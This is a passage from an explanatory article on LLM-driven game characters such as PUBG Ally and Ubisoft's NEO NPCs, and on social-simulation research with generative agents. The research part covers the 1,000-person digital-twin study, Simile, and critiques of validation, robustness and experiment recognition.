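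Running the model on the player's computer avoids these fees but requires better hardware. Smart Zoi needs an RTX 5070 Ti graphics card, which cost about $800 at the time, to run at high settings, according to esports.gg's *What is the Smart Zoi*. NVIDIA first announced PUBG Ally with an 8-billion-parameter model, but Krafton's beta used a 2-billion-parameter model, which it compressed further to fit beside the game on cards with 8 GB of memory.

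Krafton used a local model mainly to reduce delay. In its tests, replies from cloud models often came too late for live conversation between teammates. Even a fast local model is too slow for combat, where NVIDIA estimates that most players make 8–13 tiny decisions a second, such as correcting their aim. Kim and Son say dividing the work between the language model and the behaviour tree took a significant share of their engineering effort.

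Studios also lose some control over the story. Mosser told GamesIndustry.biz that a writer has to "let it go", but she remains responsible for keeping a character consistent. She let characters improvise within limits the designers set. The team still had to correct the model when it made an attractive female character flirtatious. Krafton reduced the problem by restricting Ally to one map and one game mode.

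Mosser shared other writers' worries about their jobs when she joined the project. She says she ended up creating a lot, because each character needs so much background material. Her experience is encouraging, but she is one writer on a prototype, so it doesn't show what would happen to a whole writing team. Ubisoft also uses the technology in a less risky way. Fortune (2024) reports that Ubisoft's in-house tool Ghostwriter helps write some NPC dialogue, which leaves writers free to edit the lines before players hear them.

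Another objection, which GamesIndustry.biz attributes to its managing editor, is that generated text has no human thought behind it for players to engage with. The interviewer answered that players already shape their own stories in many games. Guillemette Picard, Ubisoft's head of production technology, said people who had tried the NEO NPCs reacted differently from those who had only heard about them, though she didn't yet know whether the appeal was niche or broad. Collins (2026), in *My firm is more interested in what AI can do*, was still not fully convinced in November 2026, and wrote that AI in gaming had yet to have its "Toy Story moment".

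## Simulation research since 2023 and the dispute over its validity

Social scientists want to use generative agents to learn about real people, so they need to validate their simulations, which means checking the output against data on real people or societies. Game characters don't need this validation because they only have to entertain the player.

### What later simulations kept and changed

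Google DeepMind's Concordia (2023) keeps the searchable memories of generative agents and adds a "game master", named after the host of a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in plain language what they are trying to do, and the game master, also an LLM, works out what happens. Concordia is a toolkit, so its results depend on what other researchers build with it.

Tsinghua University's AgentSociety (2025) placed more than 10,000 agents with needs and emotions in a simulated city and exposed them to events such as a hurricane. Its developers report that the overall patterns resembled those in real societies.

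In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to Smallville, with 25 agents that observe, plan and reflect. They complained that when the original agents argued in one conversation, the argument left no trace in the next. Each Sentipolis agent therefore has a running score for how pleased, excited and in control it feels. The score halves every two simulated hours, but the program also stores the emotion with each new memory.

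Fu and colleagues compared this with the 2023 architecture on the same models. Believability rose by 35–85% with GPT-5.2, depending on which LLM judged it, and fell by 7–26% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They suspect that a small model exaggerates an emotion when its prompt describes one. Human annotators largely agreed with one of the LLM judges on a sample. Each run covered only 12 simulated hours.

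Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of part of the 2023 design in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*. They kept the weighted sum of recency, importance and relevance, and examined the importance score that an LLM gives each memory. Eight software engineers controlled some of the agents at 30 social events. Whenever one of these agents had to rate a memory, plan, reflect, speak or act, GPT-4o generated three options, and the engineer picked one or wrote a better one. GPT-4o also ranked its three options.

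If the two had chosen independently, they would have agreed about a third of the time. They agreed on importance in only 29.3% of cases, the lowest figure for any kind of decision, compared with 31.2% for plans and 47.1% for reflections. Part of the disagreement may be about what "important" means, since these annotators judged whether an output helped the agent reach its goal at the event, not how significant a memory was.

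Gao and colleagues then replaced only the importance estimator with an improved one. LLM judges scored the agents from 1 to 5 on five measures, such as being in the right place at the right time. DeepSeek-v3.2 improved on all five, but by at most 0.22 points, and GPT-4o got slightly worse on four. Training a small open-weight model on the engineers' choices at every step helped far more, adding 0.65 to 1.14 points. Better importance scores alone therefore seem to do little for an agent that still plans and acts badly.

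One of their examples closely resembles the Valentine's Day party. Isabella had to host a coffee tasting at her cafe on 14 February. Before the training, she invited nobody, another agent spread the wrong details, and no one came. After the training, she told people about the tasting, they passed the news on, and most of the participants attended.

### From invented characters to real people

Park, Bernstein and several of their co-authors based agents on real people instead of invented characters. Their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), was first posted as "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People". They built an agent for each of more than 1,000 US residents. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then completed surveys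 and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later.

The agents use only part of the 2023 architecture. The 2024 version puts the whole interview transcript into the prompt, so it doesn't need retrieval. It still uses a form of reflection, in which the LLM reads the transcript in the roles of four experts, including a psychologist and a political scientist, and the program adds the notes of whichever expert suits the question. It has no planning or simulated town because its agents only answer questions and don't simulate daily life.

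People don't always give the same answer twice, and the scoring allows for this:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents in the 2024 version matched about 69% of participants' answers. The participants themselves matched about 81% of their own earlier answers when they retook the survey. The study's best-known number, 0.85, is the first figure divided by the second. The agents got nearly a third of the answers wrong, though 0.85 is easy to misread as 85% correct.

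| Task | Result in the 2024 version |
| --- | --- |
| General Social Survey | 0.85 of people's own consistency |
| Big Five personality test | 0.80, using correlations |
| Economic games | 0.66, using correlations |
| Five published experiments | Same four effects as the human participants |

Agents given only a person's demographic details scored 0.71 on the survey, so the interview added a good deal. The weakest result is for the games, which test how people share money and trust each other with it. This matters because many simulations are about what people do, which an opinion survey doesn't measure. The agents' results on the experiments are also less impressive than they look, since GPT-4o could have learned the published findings in training.

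In the current version of the study, Park and colleagues repeat the analyses with Claude Opus 5.5 and check the survey questions for overlap with the interview. That check is necessary because a participant who tells the interviewer how they vote has already answered part of the survey. Participants were recruited to fill demographic quotas, not drawn at random, so the accuracy might differ for the US population.

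Other tests have been less favourable to these agents. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) re-runs published experiments from start to finish and finds that current agents still fall short of behaving like humans. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which digital twins, or models of specific individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views. This result is compatible with a score of 0.85, because an agent with that score still gets many answers wrong.

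For some purposes, a simpler method may be enough. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses an LLM to predict how groups will answer surveys, without interviewing anyone. On questions the researchers had held back, its predictions put about 4.5% of answers in the wrong category. That was slightly less than the 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and the 5.6% for using the national figure for every group.

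### Simile

Park, Bernstein and Percy Liang founded the company Simile with Lainie Yallen to sell simulations of people. It raised $100 million and then another $200 million in 2026. 虎嗅网's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) puts its valuation at $2 billion and lists the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy among its backers. According to 虎嗅网, Simile uses in-depth interviews to reconstruct a person's memories and decisions. 虎嗅网 also reports that Simile has built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help more patients take their medicine as prescribed.

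The strongest published support for this approach is the founders' academic work, which covers about 1,000 people and mostly measures how they answer questions. Interviewing 400,000 customers for two hours each would take 800,000 hours, so Simile presumably uses shorter interviews or builds many twins from fewer interviews. In either case, the published accuracy might not apply to its twins. Predicting who will stop taking a medicine is also a different task from predicting answers to questions, and neither the number of twins nor the company's valuation is evidence that the twins can do it.

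虎嗅网 adds that the industry has no common standard for accuracy, and that a model that reproduces past results can still fail to predict future ones. It cites Aaru, a competitor valued at nearly $1 billion, which mispredicted the 2024 US election.

### Why believable agents are not enough

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers in which LLM agents interact and represent people, including those on Smallville, Lyfe Agents and Project Sid. Twenty-two of the papers relied mainly on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other check. The judges were often the researchers or crowdworkers, and sometimes another LLM.

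Larooij and Törnberg call for operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. They give the example of social media simulations, which researchers build to find out what a change to the platform's algorithm would do. Researchers often validate these simulations by checking whether the posts read like real ones, although an algorithm's effect depends much more on who reacts to whom, and when. Larooij and Törnberg also found that most of the studies they reviewed relied on a single run.

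Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that even a simulation that reproduces a real pattern may do so for the wrong reasons. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers correctly but not in the way most people do. Similarly, news of Isabella's party might have spread through Smallville because the model's training made every agent talkative and agreeable. Such a simulation could give the wrong result if a researcher changed the conditions, for instance by making the news embarrassing.

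The 2023 paper was meant to test believability. The problem arises when others treat a believable simulated town as evidence about real towns.

Bernstein also replied to the critics more generally in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which he co-wrote with Jacy Reese Anthis, the first author, and others. They consider problems such as bias and lack of diversity solvable, and for now recommend simulations mainly for pilot and exploratory studies. This seems sensible, because a mistake in a pilot does little harm if a study with human participants follows. But it doesn't help with questions that researchers can't easily test on people, such as the effects of a new law, where simulations would be most useful.

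The 1,000-person study is a stronger answer on one point, because Park and colleagues compared each agent with the specific person it represents, as Larooij and Törnberg wrote that proper validation would often require. But the agents answered questions separately, so the study can't show whether 1,000 of them living together would make friends, spread rumours or change their minds as people would. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies without interaction from their review for this reason.

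Another dispute is whether the agents differ enough from one another. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that LLMs tend to act as an "average persona". In one number-guessing game, GPT-4, like people, favoured 33, 50 and 66, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies Wu and colleagues reviewed explicitly checked how varied the agents' behaviour was, and most of those that did found it less varied than human behaviour.

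They don't reject the method, since some patterns emerge even when agents vary little. An LLM version of Thomas Schelling's segregation model, for example, still produced segregated neighbourhoods even though its agents were fairly similar. They think researchers should limit their claims to broad patterns in groups when variety matters and the agents lack it. Detailed interviews might make agents more varied. In the 2024 version, interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and political groups, which is encouraging, but equal accuracy across groups doesn't guarantee realistic variety within them.

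### Small changes with large effects

Another worry is that results may depend on seemingly unimportant details. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Two agents played ten rounds, each with the same description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written either as a paragraph or as bullet points.

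With GPT-5.2, the agents with bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point with DeepSeek-v3.2. A researcher who used one format and one model could easily have published an effect of formatting as a finding about cooperation.

Ye and colleagues also varied the agents' memory, which is more relevant to the 2023 architecture. Changing how the program presented the earlier rounds usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Changing how much recent history they saw had no significant effect, while doubling their feed from five posts to ten made them interact slightly more with their own side. Memory was thus one of the parts that could be changed with less effect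 on the results. However, ten rounds of a game fit easily into a prompt, so this doesn't test Smallville's method of choosing a few memories from thousands.

One objection is that every method, including surveys of humans, is sensitive to such choices. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have standard checks for this sensitivity. Another objection is that nobody can test every detail on every model, so Ye and colleagues would ask for little checking of exploratory simulations and much more of those that inform policy. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) likewise ties the amount of checking to the claim, the stakes and how open-ended the simulation is. Even a thorough audit can only show that a result is stable, not that it is accurate about people.

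### Models that recognise the experiment

LLMs are trained on a great deal of social science, so a model may recognise an experiment and simply reproduce the textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given the instructions from each simulation, six recent LLMs correctly identified its aim in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for classic games of strategy and cooperation.

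The same models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents towards an outcome. This figure is less reliable, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations and tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

The re-runs are better evidence, because they show what happens when someone fixes the problem. The auditors repeated five published experiments:

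- In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- A second experiment tested whether relationships settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a shared enemy. When agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom, instead of reading it in the prompt, balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%.
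- Agents passing a message down a chain distorted it faster once the prompt stopped telling them to be accurate.
- Agents followed the majority less often when they heard others' opinions in a discussion than when the prompt listed the votes.
- In a growing social network, a few agents still collected many of the friendships after the redesign, so this result held up.

Besides hiding the aim, the second change made the task harder, so agents could have lowered the number of balanced groups by misreading the conversation. But the fake-news result is hard to dismiss, because the original prompt included a request for the behaviour that the study then reported.

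Guessing an experiment's aim doesn't necessarily change an agent's behaviour, and human participants guess too. But *The PIMMUR Principles* weakens this defence by citing a 1959 study in which an effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. The 1,000-person study has a better defence for its General Social Survey results, because a model may well recognise the survey, but recognition doesn't reveal how a particular participant answered. That defence doesn't cover the study's five published experiments, where familiarity with the usual result could help.

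The ten open-ended agent societies, the audit's category closest to Smallville, did well on several counts. All gave their agents memories and real interaction, and the models seldom identified the simulation's purpose, probably because simulating a town's daily life doesn't test a famous hypothesis they could recognise. But none had used data from real societies as its reference, at least among those the auditors could score on this point.
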